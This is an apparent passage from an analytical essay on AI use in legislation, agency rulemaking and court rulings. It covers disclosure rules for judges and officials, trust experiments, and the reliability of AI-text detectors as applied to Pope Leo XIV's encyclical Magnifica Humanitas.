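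If the legislators had asked the AI after its update, nine fewer states would be debating a bill that makes tenants prove bad faith, even though no legislator, landlord or tenant had changed their mind. A general change in training could have this effect even if the company never thought about tenancy law.

A reporter who noticed twelve similar bills would probably suspect that a landlords' association was behind them, but find none. Software that traces model bills might not help, since an AI model can word the same condition differently each time. Judges might take the states' agreement as a sign that experts favour the condition. Later AI models would train on the new laws and become more likely to repeat the condition.

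Kolt calls the general risk a "legal monoculture". Companies build most AI tools on a handful of leading models, so the tool that drafts a statute and the tool that later helps a judge interpret it may share the same flaws. The numbers in the deposit example are invented, and good drafting lawyers might remove more than a quarter of such phrases. But they might also leave a clause alone because it is legally sound. In Porto Alegre, the drafting office rewrote ChatGPT's articles but kept both provisions that the sponsor had never thought of.

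### More detailed laws with less outside help

In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier argue that legislators need to write more detailed laws whether or not they use AI. One reason is political division. A study they cite found that major US laws passed between 1993 and 2014 were 65% more complex when one party held the White House and the other controlled at least part of Congress. Legislators who distrust the president leave agencies less discretion. Another reason is the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress now has more reason to spell out the results it wants.

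Few legislators have the staff to draft detailed bills themselves. Sanders and Schneier cite research on state bills that found the most borrowed text in legislatures with the fewest resources. Lobbyists offer free expertise and drafting in return for influence. An AI model can provide information on almost any subject and work through thousands of pages, so it could give a small office some of the help it now gets from lobbyists. AI could also let legislatures settle details they now leave to agencies.

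AI can also catch drafting mistakes. If an insurance bill repeatedly lists the same types of disaster but leaves one out in a single place, software is likely to flag the omission. Such mistakes can have serious effects. In 2015, a legal challenge based on four badly drafted words in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, put the care of more than seven million Americans at risk.

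Monique Priestley is a member of Vermont's House of Representatives. The state's legislators have no offices or paid staff. She told McQue that she used a language model to compare how states protect the personal data they hold, which led her to a Californian law. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on the Californian law. The model found a source (step 2 on the scale of AI assistance), and anyone who doubts the bill can look at how that law has worked.

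Sanders and Schneier consider the risks "not dramatically different" from those of today, since lobbyists already steer policy. Schneier told Raconteur that the lobbyists' influence on bills is "so disgusting, it's hard to do worse". That may be true of a single bill, but the argument is weaker when an AI model writes the text, because a lobby usually has opponents. A tenants' union will read a landlords' model bill with suspicion and look for words like "in bad faith". If the union's allies in the legislature use the same AI model as everyone else, they may put the phrase in their own bills.

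Lobbyists can use AI too. Sanders and Schneier accept that AI tools can find loopholes or help to create them. Priestley reports that some policy staff worry lobbyists will give committees AI-written amendments that never reach the legislature's lawyers, although she knows of no case where this has happened.

Moving detail from regulations into statutes would also change who can contest it. An agency has to defend a safety limit to commenters and in court, but Congress could put the same limit in a statute without giving reasons. Voters can remove members of Congress but not agency staff, so the change would make lawmaking more democratic if members had considered the limit. If an AI model supplied the limit and nobody discussed it, the public would lose the agency's explanation without gaining a legislative debate.

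### Who can tilt the model

The makers of drafting tools have a stake in any law about AI. A company could train its model to favor voluntary standards over legal duties, for example, and the bias would be hard to see in any one draft. Priestley has wondered about this. When she asked a model for evidence that AI harms children, business or society, she was surprised that it gave her some. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that discusses AI's risks openly when asked can still draft weak penalties if the prompt doesn't mention them.

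A government can also bias the model. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed contract terms for AI that included ideological standards for its output, meant to prevent "woke AI". If vendors adjusted their models to comply, this could affect drafts in every agency that bought them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, worries about slant in the opposite political direction and slant from business. Its memo, *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), describes the order against "woke AI" as an attempt to justify using Musk's Grok model across the government. Musk also runs companies that federal agencies regulate.

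Agencies cannot easily investigate the models they use. *FAR from the APA* explains that they mostly buy AI under purchasing rules for ordinary commercial products, which favour speed and limit the buyer to terms customary in the market. Ordinary customers don't get details of a model's training data, so neither does the government. The post argues that an agency therefore cannot rule out that the model relied on factors the law forbids the agency to consider, such as racial stereotypes. It recommends slower, negotiated contracts for any AI that helps to make rules. That would help, but even complete training data would rarely explain a particular phrase in a draft.

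### Reviewing drafts and reading comments

A long AI draft needs experienced reviewers, and the Transportation Department has fewer of them than before. According to ProPublica, its workforce of 57,000 has lost almost 4,000 people under the second Trump administration, including more than 100 lawyers. One employee concluded from the December demonstration that staff would only "proofread this machine product". Proofreading is a poor way to find omissions, such as a missing exception for school buses. Skerry thinks experts would take longer to check an AI-built set of evidence than to assemble it themselves, because they would also have to look for what the model had left out. This is plausible for a complex safety rule, but less so for an amendment that updates an address or a cross-reference.

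Public comments are supposed to catch what agency staff miss, but both staff and commenters now use AI. Skerry describes how Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. Officials cannot easily tell whether such comments come from residents who wanted help with their writing or from one campaign inventing public support. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue that agencies may begin to ignore all comments if they can't tell which are real.

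Agencies have a reasonable case for using software to sort such large volumes of comments, as earlier administrations did, but sorting by sentiment can miss the facts in a comment. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect sentiment. If a truck driver writes that he supports a new braking standard, but that the stopping distance in paragraph 4 is impossible for a loaded tanker on a wet road, the software could correctly record him as a supporter while the agency misses the problem with the stopping distance.

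The law on relying on summaries of public comments predates AI. According to another post on Notice & Comment, a federal appeals court has warned that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach their duty to consider comments. The same reasoning could apply to a model's summaries. At an expert discussion described in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary*, one participant suggested letting AI sort and summarise submissions while people judge their substance. This is sensible if those people read at least a sample of the comments in every category, not only the summaries.

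### Making the influence visible

A provenance record is a stored account of how a text was made, covering tools, prompts, drafts, edits and checks. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests that people use the comment process to demand this information. His organisation, Governing for Impact, did so over a proposed rule on federal employment. It asked which AI product, if any, the agency had used, how it had bought and adapted the tool, what staff had entered, what the tool had produced, how staff had used and checked the results, and whether outsiders had taken part. Ascher argues that agencies are already legally required to disclose the data and assumptions behind a rule and to explain any computer model they rely on. He concedes that some uses of AI may fall outside this duty, but an agency probably still has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that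 raises the issue.

The questions would be more useful if agencies and legislatures answered them provision by provision. For the deposit bill, the legislature might record that "in bad faith" came from the model and not from the sponsor's request, that a legislative lawyer warned it would make claims harder to win, and that the sponsor kept it. A journalist or tenant would then know whom to question. A 1993 executive order set a precedent for recording hidden influence this way when it told agencies to publicly identify the changes they had made to a rule at the suggestion of the White House's review office.

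Software can save prompts and versions automatically, but only people can record why they kept a clause. Under pressure, they may ask a model to write these explanations afterwards, which would defeat the purpose. Short notes written at the time would be harder to fake, and limiting them to provisions that change someone's rights or costs would make them less work to keep.

Treating prompts as public records would show what officials asked AI for. If a ministry requested "the weakest limit that would survive a court challenge", the public should be able to learn that. But officials also need to explore bad ideas privately, and if every prompt became public at once, some would switch to personal accounts. A reasonable compromise is to require officials to keep all prompts and release those behind a rule once it is final. For federal agencies, this would mean narrowing the exemption for internal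 drafts and advice. Legislatures exempt from records laws would have to adopt the practice themselves, and their members have little incentive to do so.

Publishing a drafting tool's standing instructions, such as a preference for short rules or for keeping costs to business low, would be easier. Legislative drafting offices already publish style manuals, and these instructions are similar but have more influence on policy. SweetREX's instructions, for example, would show how it classified a regulation as unneeded. They would not reveal habits a model acquired in training, such as frequent use of the phrase "in bad faith".

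Independent testers could find some of those habits without the vendor's cooperation, as long as they had access to the tool. They could request the deposit bill a thousand times, count how often the phrase appears, and then repeat the test with requests from a tenants' group and a landlords' group. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, suggested to McQue that trained people and models should look for errors in the same draft legislation so that researchers can compare the results. An auditor could run a similar test with comments by hiding a few substantive ones, like the truck driver's, in a large batch.

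Testing covers only the issues that testers think of, and a legislature produces thousands of clauses on obscure subjects. Testers would therefore do best to start with subjects that affect the vendor's interests and with choices that recur in many laws, such as who has to prove what and how large a penalty is. They would also have to repeat the tests after every update, or an agency could be relying on results for a version the vendor had already replaced.

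## What should be disclosed, and to whom

Tests can reveal a drafting tool's tendencies, but not whether a judge or minister used it on a particular text. Usually only the people who prepared the text know that, so outsiders rely on them to disclose it. How much officials should disclose depends on who the reader is and what they could do with the information.

### Audiences and forms

Fellow decision-makers, such as the other judges on a panel, need to know about AI use before they vote. Rosário's colleagues in Porto Alegre learned of ChatGPT's role six days after the ordinance took effect, when they could do little but comment. The parties to a case need to know while they can still appeal. Voters, journalists and researchers seldom need to know how a particular ruling was drafted, but they have an interest in a court or ministry's usual practice. Auditors, such as appeal courts, inspectors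 and conduct commissions, need the most detail and can keep it confidential.

An institution can publish a general policy on AI, put a note in each document, answer people who ask, or keep a full provenance record. A policy suits the public, but it only covers what judges may do, so someone who has lost a case needs a note on how her judge used AI. A provenance record would be too long for her to read and would expose the judge's deliberations, so it suits auditors. Colleagues only need to be told that AI was used, for example in a line on the cover sheet of a draft.

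Staff also have to tell the official who signs a document that they used AI to draft it. Neals could not have disclosed his intern's use of ChatGPT, because he did not know about it. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges in England and Wales should discuss AI with any clerks or assistants who use it for them.

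Answering on request is the weakest form of disclosure, since people rarely ask about something they don't suspect, and officials can refuse. Thomas Elsbury, who specialises in tax relief for research and development, noticed similar wording in letters from HMRC, the UK tax authority, rejecting claims for this relief. In December 2023 he made a freedom of information request about the responsible team's use of language models. HMRC at first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). Later it refused to confirm or deny using AI, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) reports that a tribunal ordered HMRC to answer because the public interest in transparency outweighed its objections.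 The order came more than a year and a half after the request. A company normally has 30 days to appeal against a tax decision, so an answer that slow would come too late to help it.

### Three notes for one ruling

Suppose a judge finally rules against the tenant whose rent arrived five days late because of a bank's mistake. She used a model to summarise the bank's letters and to turn her outline of the reasons into prose. She could disclose this in a bare note, a task note or a full note:

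- Bare note: "AI was used in preparing this judgment."
- Task note: "The judge used an AI tool to summarise documents and to help draft this judgment. She has reviewed the judgment and is responsible for it."
- Full note: "The judge used Copilot Chat, the court's approved tool, for two tasks. It summarised the bank's letters (exhibits 4 to 9, 212 pages). The judge read exhibits 4 to 7 in full and checked the summary of exhibits 8 and 9 against the pages it cited. After she had decided the case and written a two-page outline of her reasons, the tool turned the outline into paragraphs 14 to 31, which she revised. Her clerk opened and read all eleven cases cited. The court will keep the prompts and drafts until the time for appeal has passed."

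The tenant cannot tell from the bare note whether the model corrected the judge's spelling or proposed the outcome. She can ignore the note or suspect the whole ruling, but suspicion alone would probably not win her an appeal. Chubut's top court, for example, wanted proof of concrete harm.

The task note is more useful, because the tenant's lawyer now knows the judge may have missed something in the documents. But the lawyer doesn't know where in the 212 pages to look, or whether "reviewed" means an afternoon's work or a glance.

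With the full note, the tenant's lawyer can go straight to exhibits 8 and 9, where the judge saw only the pages that the summary cited. If page 190 contains a letter in which the landlord agreed to wait for the money, and the ruling does not mention it, he has a specific ground of appeal. If he finds nothing, he can advise his client not to waste money on an appeal. If one of the eleven cases turns out not to exist, a conduct commission knows whom to question.

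The full note can still be false, and a judge in a hurry could ask a model to write it. It also takes perhaps ten minutes to prepare, which is reasonable for an eviction but too long for a three-sentence order extending a deadline.

### What courts require of lawyers and judges

In interim guidance of July 2025, the US federal courts asked judges and staff to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether disclosure fits their other duties, including confidentiality. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described the guidance as "temporary guideposts". No final guidance had replaced it by September 2026, when Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the courts' AI task force, said more might come within the next year. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, adds that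 the task force has identified more than 60 questions and made 30 recommendations. The courts never published the 2025 guidance, and the public learned of its advice on disclosure from a letter to Senator Grassley about rulings by Judges Neals and Wingate.

Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, as Judge Xavier Rodriguez explains in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

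Under their guidance, English judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, though they are personally responsible for it and must always read the underlying documents. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that a general policy added in October 2026 requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output they use. They may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. The public therefore knows quite a lot about how English judges may use AI, but the parties to a case have no general right to know how a particular judge used it.

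Colin Birss issued that policy as the lead judge for AI. He also chaired a working group on AI in the documents that lawyers and witnesses prepare. The group made its final recommendations in the same month, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Under its proposals, lawyers would not have to declare AI help with a document that names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, because the court wants their evidence in their own words. Expert witnesses would have to describe their use of AI in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence.

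It is sensible to treat legal arguments and witness statements differently, because a legal argument is as good as the law it relies on, whoever phrased it, while a witness statement is worth little if it doesn't come from the witness's memory. A judgment resembles both, since its force comes from the judge's office but the loser is entitled to have that judge weigh the evidence. If judges applied the test for witnesses to themselves, they would not need to mention that a model corrected their grammar, but they would have to disclose that it summarized the testimony or drafted the reasons.

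Some courts require much more disclosure from lawyers than from judges. Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required parties to state in the first paragraph of a document if AI generated any of its content. They need not do so if AI only criticised or suggested changes to text that a person had written. The court has promised not to use AI to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public, but judges do not give the parties in each case a matching declaration. In 2026, Connecticut's judges chose to require verification rather than disclosure. Lawyers and people without lawyers must independently check any citations and evidence that AI produced, or risk losing the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

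There are reasons to set stricter disclosure rules for lawyers than for judges, since lawyers argue for one side and have no deliberations to keep confidential. But the effects of an error are a reason to be stricter with judges. "When judges do it, it becomes the law," Scott Schlegel says in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. No opponent checks a ruling before it takes effect.

California's rule on generative AI, in effect since September 2025, governs the courts themselves. A court that allows the technology must have a policy requiring a label on any work for the public that consists entirely of AI output. California Courts (2025) explained in advance that the model policy covers court staff in all their work but judges only outside their adjudicative role. A small-claims leaflet written entirely by a model therefore needs a label, but a ruling drafted by a model does not.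 A separate standard advises judges to consider disclosure when they use AI to create content for the public.

In a 2024 decision that accepted a judge's use of ChatGPT, Colombia's Constitutional Court required judges to disclose that they have used AI, how extensively, and where in the document the results appear.

### The European Union's label

The EU's AI Act includes a labelling duty that could apply to official texts. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk court tools, did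 not delay it. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) explains that the relief planned for Article 50 concerned the separate duty to mark AI output so that software can detect it.

In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) lists public administration and the administration of justice among matters of public interest. Nearly every regulation or ruling deals with such a matter. It is less clear that a government publishes a regulation "to inform" people, since a regulation's main purpose is to bind them. Press summaries and explanatory documents fit that wording better.

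The exemption matters more than the duty to disclose, because someone is normally responsible for an official document. The Commission wants a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting grammar, running an automated review or giving cursory approval does not count. If someone uses AI to change the substance after the final approval, the exemption no longer applies. A judge who approved a ruling and then had a chatbot rework one section would have to review that section again for the exemption to apply.

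For example, a weather institute has to label AI-written storm warnings if it posts them without review, but a civil protection agency does not have to label AI-written safety warnings that its official has approved.

In effect, Article 50(4) requires an agency to review AI-generated text or label it. That is a good rule for a busy agency, but it makes a missing label hard to interpret. The official may have used no AI, used it and checked the result, or broken the law. The person who did the review also decides whether it was good enough. And because the duty covers only published text, it does not apply to an internal memo containing an AI-generated recommendation, even if the official then writes up that recommendation by hand.

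### A judge who disclosed voluntarily

In August 2025 Christopher McNall, a tax judge in the UK's First-tier Tribunal, disclosed more about his use of AI than the guidance for judges required. His decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) ends with eight paragraphs on the subject. The case involved eleven appeals over capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake, and the taxpayers wanted HMRC to hand over documents. McNall considered five written submissions, held no hearing and granted part of the request.

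He explained that the task suited AI because it was a separate procedural question, the arguments were entirely in writing, and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. He had "principally" used AI to summarise the documents, and he treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research, and he described the weighing of the arguments as "entirely mine".

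The parties could act on this disclosure. HMRC's lawyers could compare their own submissions with the ruling's account of HMRC's objections, and they had 56 days to ask for permission to appeal if a point was missing. The disclosure is still incomplete. The word "principally" leaves room for other uses, and McNall does not explain how he checked the summaries. He describes Copilot Chat, the private tool available to judges, but does not quite say that he used it.

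Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described McNall's decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the UK. The headline goes further than McNall, who described AI summaries, not an AI draft of the ruling. His section on AI begins, "I have used AI in the production of this decision", without specifying how, and readers who stopped there could easily have assumed he used it for more than summaries.

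### Disclosure and trust

If the trial judge in Chubut had stated what the chatbot did, the appeal judges would have had more evidence than a stray sentence. Disclosure also lets institutions learn from their mistakes. Suppose a court issues 1,000 rulings a year using AI summaries and 1,000 without them, and has to correct 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. If every ruling carried a note saying whether AI summaries were used, the court would see that the summaries might be causing errors, and could check whether those cases were harder. Without the notes, it would know only that it had corrected 40 rulings.

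Supporters of disclosure also argue that being found out does more damage than disclosing. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this in thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, published in 2025. Participants read about a person or organisation doing a job and rated how much they trusted them. Some were told that the person or organisation had disclosed using AI. Disclosure consistently lowered trust, by about 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for an investment fund and 20% for a graphic designer. Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann changed the wording of the disclosure and when disclosure was compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology. In the last experiment, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

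Disclosing AI use reduces trust and being exposed reduces it more, but this gives an individual little reason to disclose. If exposure loses one and a half times as much trust as disclosure, a judge who cares only about her own reputation is better off staying silent unless she thinks the chance of exposure is above two in three. The chance is usually far lower, because most uses of AI don't leave a fake case in the ruling. A court has more to lose than one judge, because each exposure makes people doubt her colleagues too. The experiments therefore give more support to a rule requiring every judge to disclose than to leaving the choice to each judge.

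These studies did not involve judges or ministers, and participants rated strangers based on a short description. More trust is also not always better, since a disclosure note has worked if it makes people less confident in a ruling that nobody checked.

Like Avery's experiments, other studies of courts suggest that people care which task the AI did. In a survey published by Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel in 2024, respondents generally considered algorithms fairer for gathering information than for analysing it, choosing the decision or carrying it out. In a 2022 article, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people thought human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the gap narrowed, and might even close, when the AI court offered a hearing and a decision that people could understand. A note that mentions only the use of AI omits the facts on which these people based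 their opinions.

### The case against disclosure

The experiments also support the main objection to disclosure, which is that it stigmatizes harmless uses. A dyslexic judge who dictates a ruling and has a model correct the spelling could be stigmatized about as much as one who has a model write the reasons. Judges might then avoid tools that would improve their work. This is a good reason to exempt corrections to a person's own text, as Canada's Federal Court does for parties. It is a weaker reason to exempt a model's summary of the evidence, since the losing party may be right to worry about that.

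Another objection is that judges, like the officials who draft rules, need to explore ideas in private. If the losing party could read a judge's exchange with a model, he would quote her doubts on appeal, and she might stop asking for the best case against her own view. That is a strong argument against publishing prompts, but a note listing the model's tasks and the checks on its work would reveal nothing about what she thought of the case. Judges rarely disclose a clerk's drafting, but lawyers know what to expect of clerks and don't yet have a settled idea of what judges do with AI.

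A final objection is that people ignore notices that appear everywhere. Since the 1980s, a California law known as Proposition 65 has required businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that can cause cancer or birth defects. Many businesses post a warning without measuring anything, because a sign costs less than a lawsuit, and people ignore it. The same could happen with "AI was used", since legal databases, word processors and citation checkers now contain AI. The objection is right about notes that say only that AI was used, but "my clerk opened and read all eleven cases cited" would be worth stating even in a ruling prepared without AI.

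### How few people declare it

Scientists have had disclosure rules for several years, so how well they have complied is a guide to what courts and agencies could expect. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu studied 5,114 journals in 2025 and found that 70% had adopted policies on AI, most of which required disclosure. AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast in journals with policies as in journals without them. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, explicitly disclosed using AI. Even if the search missed nine out of ten disclosures, the true rate would be about 1%.

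The American Association for Cancer Research ran the detector Pangram on submissions to its ten journals and flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024. The journals required authors to declare AI use, but fewer than a quarter had done so. Some may have thought that polishing their English did not count. Still, they had a written rule to follow and an editor who could reject their work. The politicians whose texts Suvanto and colleagues examined had less reason to disclose AI use, so it is unsurprising that they did not.

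Courts could make it harder to leave AI use undisclosed by having judges complete a short form about it for every ruling, with "none" as a possible answer. A judge who doesn't mention in a ruling that she used ChatGPT can say that she forgot or that nobody asked, but if she wrote "none" on the form, she made a false statement. The form could stay with the court's administrators, who would use it to count errors. The parties would get a note whenever AI had supplied sources, summaries or reasons that they could check. An order granting fourteen more days for an expert report would not need a note.

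## Detecting undisclosed AI drafting

People who suspect an official of undisclosed AI use often run the text through an AI-text detector. This works fairly well for a large collection of documents, because researchers can estimate how many false alarms to expect and subtract them from the total, as with the British parliamentary statements. That correction doesn't help with an accusation against one judge or ministry, because it can't show whether the flag on a particular document is right.

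### How detectors work

Detectors work only from the wording of a text. Some are trained classifiers, the best known of which is Pangram. Its developers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, described their method in 2024. They collect documents written by people and have language models write a counterpart to each one, on the same subject and of similar length. They then train a neural network to tell the two apart. Because both texts cover the same subject, the network has to rely on style. Next they look for human documents that the network wrongly labels as AI, have models write counterparts to those, and train it again. The finished detector gives a score but no reasons that a reader could check.

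Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can assign a probability to each word of a document, given the words before it. If the words had, on average, one chance in ten of appearing, the text's perplexity is 10. Less predictable text has higher perplexity. Models pick likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity.

Perplexity alone is misleading when the subject is odd. If someone asks a chatbot for a regulation on keeping bees in trams, the answer will contain unlikely words even though a machine wrote it. Binoculars, a method that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by using two similar models. It uses one model to score how unlikely the text is, then divides this by the score that the same model gives to the other model's predictions at the same points. A low ratio means that the text is about as predictable as a model's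 own choices. In its developers' tests, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging about one human text in 10,000.

Those tests did not settle how well the detector would work on other kinds of writing. Source Library's *Did an AI Write the Pope's AI Encyclical?* (2026), by a digital library that uses AI to transcribe and translate old books, points out that canonical quotations and doctrinal formulas are predictable to a model because they appear many times in its training data. A person who strings together quotations from scripture can therefore produce text that looks AI-generated.

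### What a flag is worth

A false positive is a human text that the detector flags as AI, and a false negative is an AI text that it misses. Suppose a court runs a detector over 10,000 rulings, and it catches 80% of the AI-drafted ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The probability that a flagged ruling was AI-drafted then depends heavily on how common AI drafting is.

| | One ruling in ten is AI-drafted | One in a hundred is AI-drafted |
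|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted rulings | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Other rulings | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 45% |

In the right-hand column, more than half of the judges whose rulings the detector flagged had not used AI to draft them, although the detector was equally accurate in both columns. If a better detector wrongly flagged only one ruling in 10,000, about 99% of its flags would be right even when AI drafting was rare.

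A detector's false positive rate varies among writers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of a set of English exam essays by non-native speakers. Today's best detectors are far better, but their error rates should still be checked on the kind of writing under suspicion.

Testing a long document one paragraph at a time, as people often do, makes false flags likely. If each paragraph of a human-written text has a 1% chance of a false flag, a text with 245 paragraphs will have two or three on average, and the chance of at least one is 91%. The British parliamentary detector had this problem on a smaller scale, with far more false flags on single paragraphs than on whole texts. A single flagged paragraph from a long document is therefore weak evidence of AI drafting.

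### The flags in *Magnifica Humanitas*

The most prominent case so far is *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published on 25 May 2026. It has 245 numbered points (LaPresse, 2026) and is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Within days, Linch Zhang argued in *Claude, Author of the Humanitas* that a model, most likely Anthropic's Claude, had written significant parts of it. Zhang reads AI text regularly for work, and some passages had struck him as too smooth.

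Zhang pasted the first twenty paragraphs of Leo XIV's encyclical into Pangram, which flagged 11% of the text and rated paragraphs 7 and 8 the most likely to be AI-written. Spot checks elsewhere in the encyclical were similarly uneven, with some passages at 0% and others well above it. Pangram rated the first twenty paragraphs of each of the previous four encyclicals as fully human, along with samples from Benedict XVI, John Paul II and two earlier popes named Leo, and the speech in which Leo XIV presented the encyclical. Zhang concluded that some Vatican officials had relied heavily on AI while most, probably including the pope, had not.

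Larger figures soon circulated. Belshaw, in *Did the Pope use AI to write about the dangers of AI?*, quotes The Verge, a technology news site, which ran about 2,000 words of the encyclical through Pangram and got an estimate of 46%. Another person tested the encyclical section by section and found 62% of the first chapter flagged. The 46% then spread as a figure for the whole encyclical, though it came from about a twentieth of the text. These two percentages and the earlier one don't conflict, because they cover different passages, but none of them is an estimate for the whole document.

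Random false positives are unlikely to explain these results. Even at a false positive rate of 1% per paragraph, the chance of two or more false flags in the first twenty paragraphs is under 2%, and random errors would not cover 62% of a chapter. If the flags are wrong, some feature of this prose must be causing systematic errors in Pangram.

### Could Pangram be wrong about encyclicals?

Pangram's maker puts the detector's false positive rate at about one in 10,000. *No, Magnifica Humanitas is not AI written*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pangram's results on earlier encyclicals prove nothing because those texts were surely in its training data, labelled as human. It adds that published tests of the detector did not include texts like encyclicals.

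The training-data objection also weakens some of the independent evidence. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several detectors on 1,992 human passages and AI-written counterparts, and Pangram made almost no errors. But the human passages came from public collections that predate chatbots, as a commenter on the reply noted, so Pangram's developers could have trained on them. They could also have trained on the Italian newspaper articles used in another test, where the false positive rate was below 0.1%, and on the American and Chinese government documents from 2021 in which Pangram found almost no AI text. The result for government documents would otherwise be the most relevant, since official documents are formal and often written by committees.

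Two other tests avoid the problem. For a 2025 paper, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer used magazine articles from 2022 to 2024, and Pangram appears to have wrongly flagged three of 150, though some of those may have contained AI text. An anonymous project called VeryFinePrint scanned old printed books that its makers could not find online, and Pangram flagged none of 8,000 passages. If that result is sound, Pangram probably wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,500 passages from such books.

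Commenters also made a good argument against the objection itself. If Pangram's developers had trained it on earlier encyclicals, it should have learned to associate their style with human authors, making it less likely to falsely flag a new one. This is not conclusive, because a classifier can memorise particular texts without learning much about their style. There is also a little evidence that Pangram makes errors on religious prose. One reader of Zhang's post reported that it had confidently flagged a single paragraph of a religious essay whose author had written in the same style since before language models existed. The same reader later thought it more likely than not that someone had used AI on the encyclical.

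Zhang tested the encyclical because it already sounded like AI to him. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Claude, Author of the Humanitas* argued that this selection makes a flag less informative, because human writers who happen to sound like AI are more likely both to attract suspicion and to be wrongly flagged by a detector. The size of this effect is unknown. If one in ten suspicious-sounding texts were AI-drafted, and Pangram flagged 80% of those and 5% of the human-written ones, 64% of its flags would be right. Zhang thought AI use on the internet was already so common that the point made no practical difference, but nobody knows how common it is in papal documents.

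Another commenter proposed testing the detector on obscure religious and institutional texts from before 2022, matched to the encyclical in language and formality. Zhang offered to run any ten documents the commenter chose through it. That would help more than testing another famous encyclical, because it would measure how often the detector wrongly flags human-written texts of this kind.

Detectors are less reliable on AI-edited text than on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi reported in 2025 that many detectors flag human writing that a model has only lightly polished, and that they struggle to tell light polishing from heavy rewriting. Pangram seems more likely to miss AI text than to wrongly flag human text. When Zhang had a model turn his own outline into a draft (step 4 on the scale of AI assistance), Pangram detected it only some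 of the time.

### Dashes and "genuinely"

Zhang also counted features that are common in AI writing. He found 127 em-dashes in the English text and none in *Dilexit Nos*, a 2024 encyclical by Pope Francis of similar length. Francis's English texts use the shorter en-dash for the same purpose, so Source Library rightly counted both kinds.

| Encyclical | Pope and year | Dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
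| *Spe Salvi* | Benedict XVI, 2007 | 8.03 |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Leo XIV, 2026 | 3.14 |
| *Caritas in Veritate* | Benedict XVI, 2009 | 2.71 |
| *Fides et Ratio* | John Paul II, 1998 | 2.42 |
| *Fratelli Tutti* | Francis, 2020 | 1.07 |
| *Dilexit Nos* | Francis, 2024 | 0.83 |
| *Laudato Si'* | Francis, 2015 | 0.61 |
| *Rerum Novarum* | Leo XIII, 1891 | 0.00 |

Source Library says it compares *Magnifica Humanitas* with eight human encyclicals, but the eight in its table include *Magnifica Humanitas* itself, so there are only seven. *Magnifica Humanitas* still has the second-highest rate of dashes in the table, which is high but within the human range. Leo's speeches and homilies have a similarly high rate, which suggests a habit of the pope or his staff. Zhang himself had written that the two kinds of dash should probably be counted together.

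The word "genuinely" is a better clue, since Claude is known for overusing it. It occurs nine times in *Magnifica Humanitas* and never in *Dilexit Nos*, and Zhang found it no more than three times in any other encyclical he scanned. He discounted two of the nine, one in a quotation from Benedict XVI and one where the meaning needed it. Source Library reported that the encyclical's overall use of words associated with AI was closest to that of *Fides et Ratio*, but gave no separate count for "genuinely". The remaining seven uses in 42,000 words could still come from one English-speaking drafter who likes the word.

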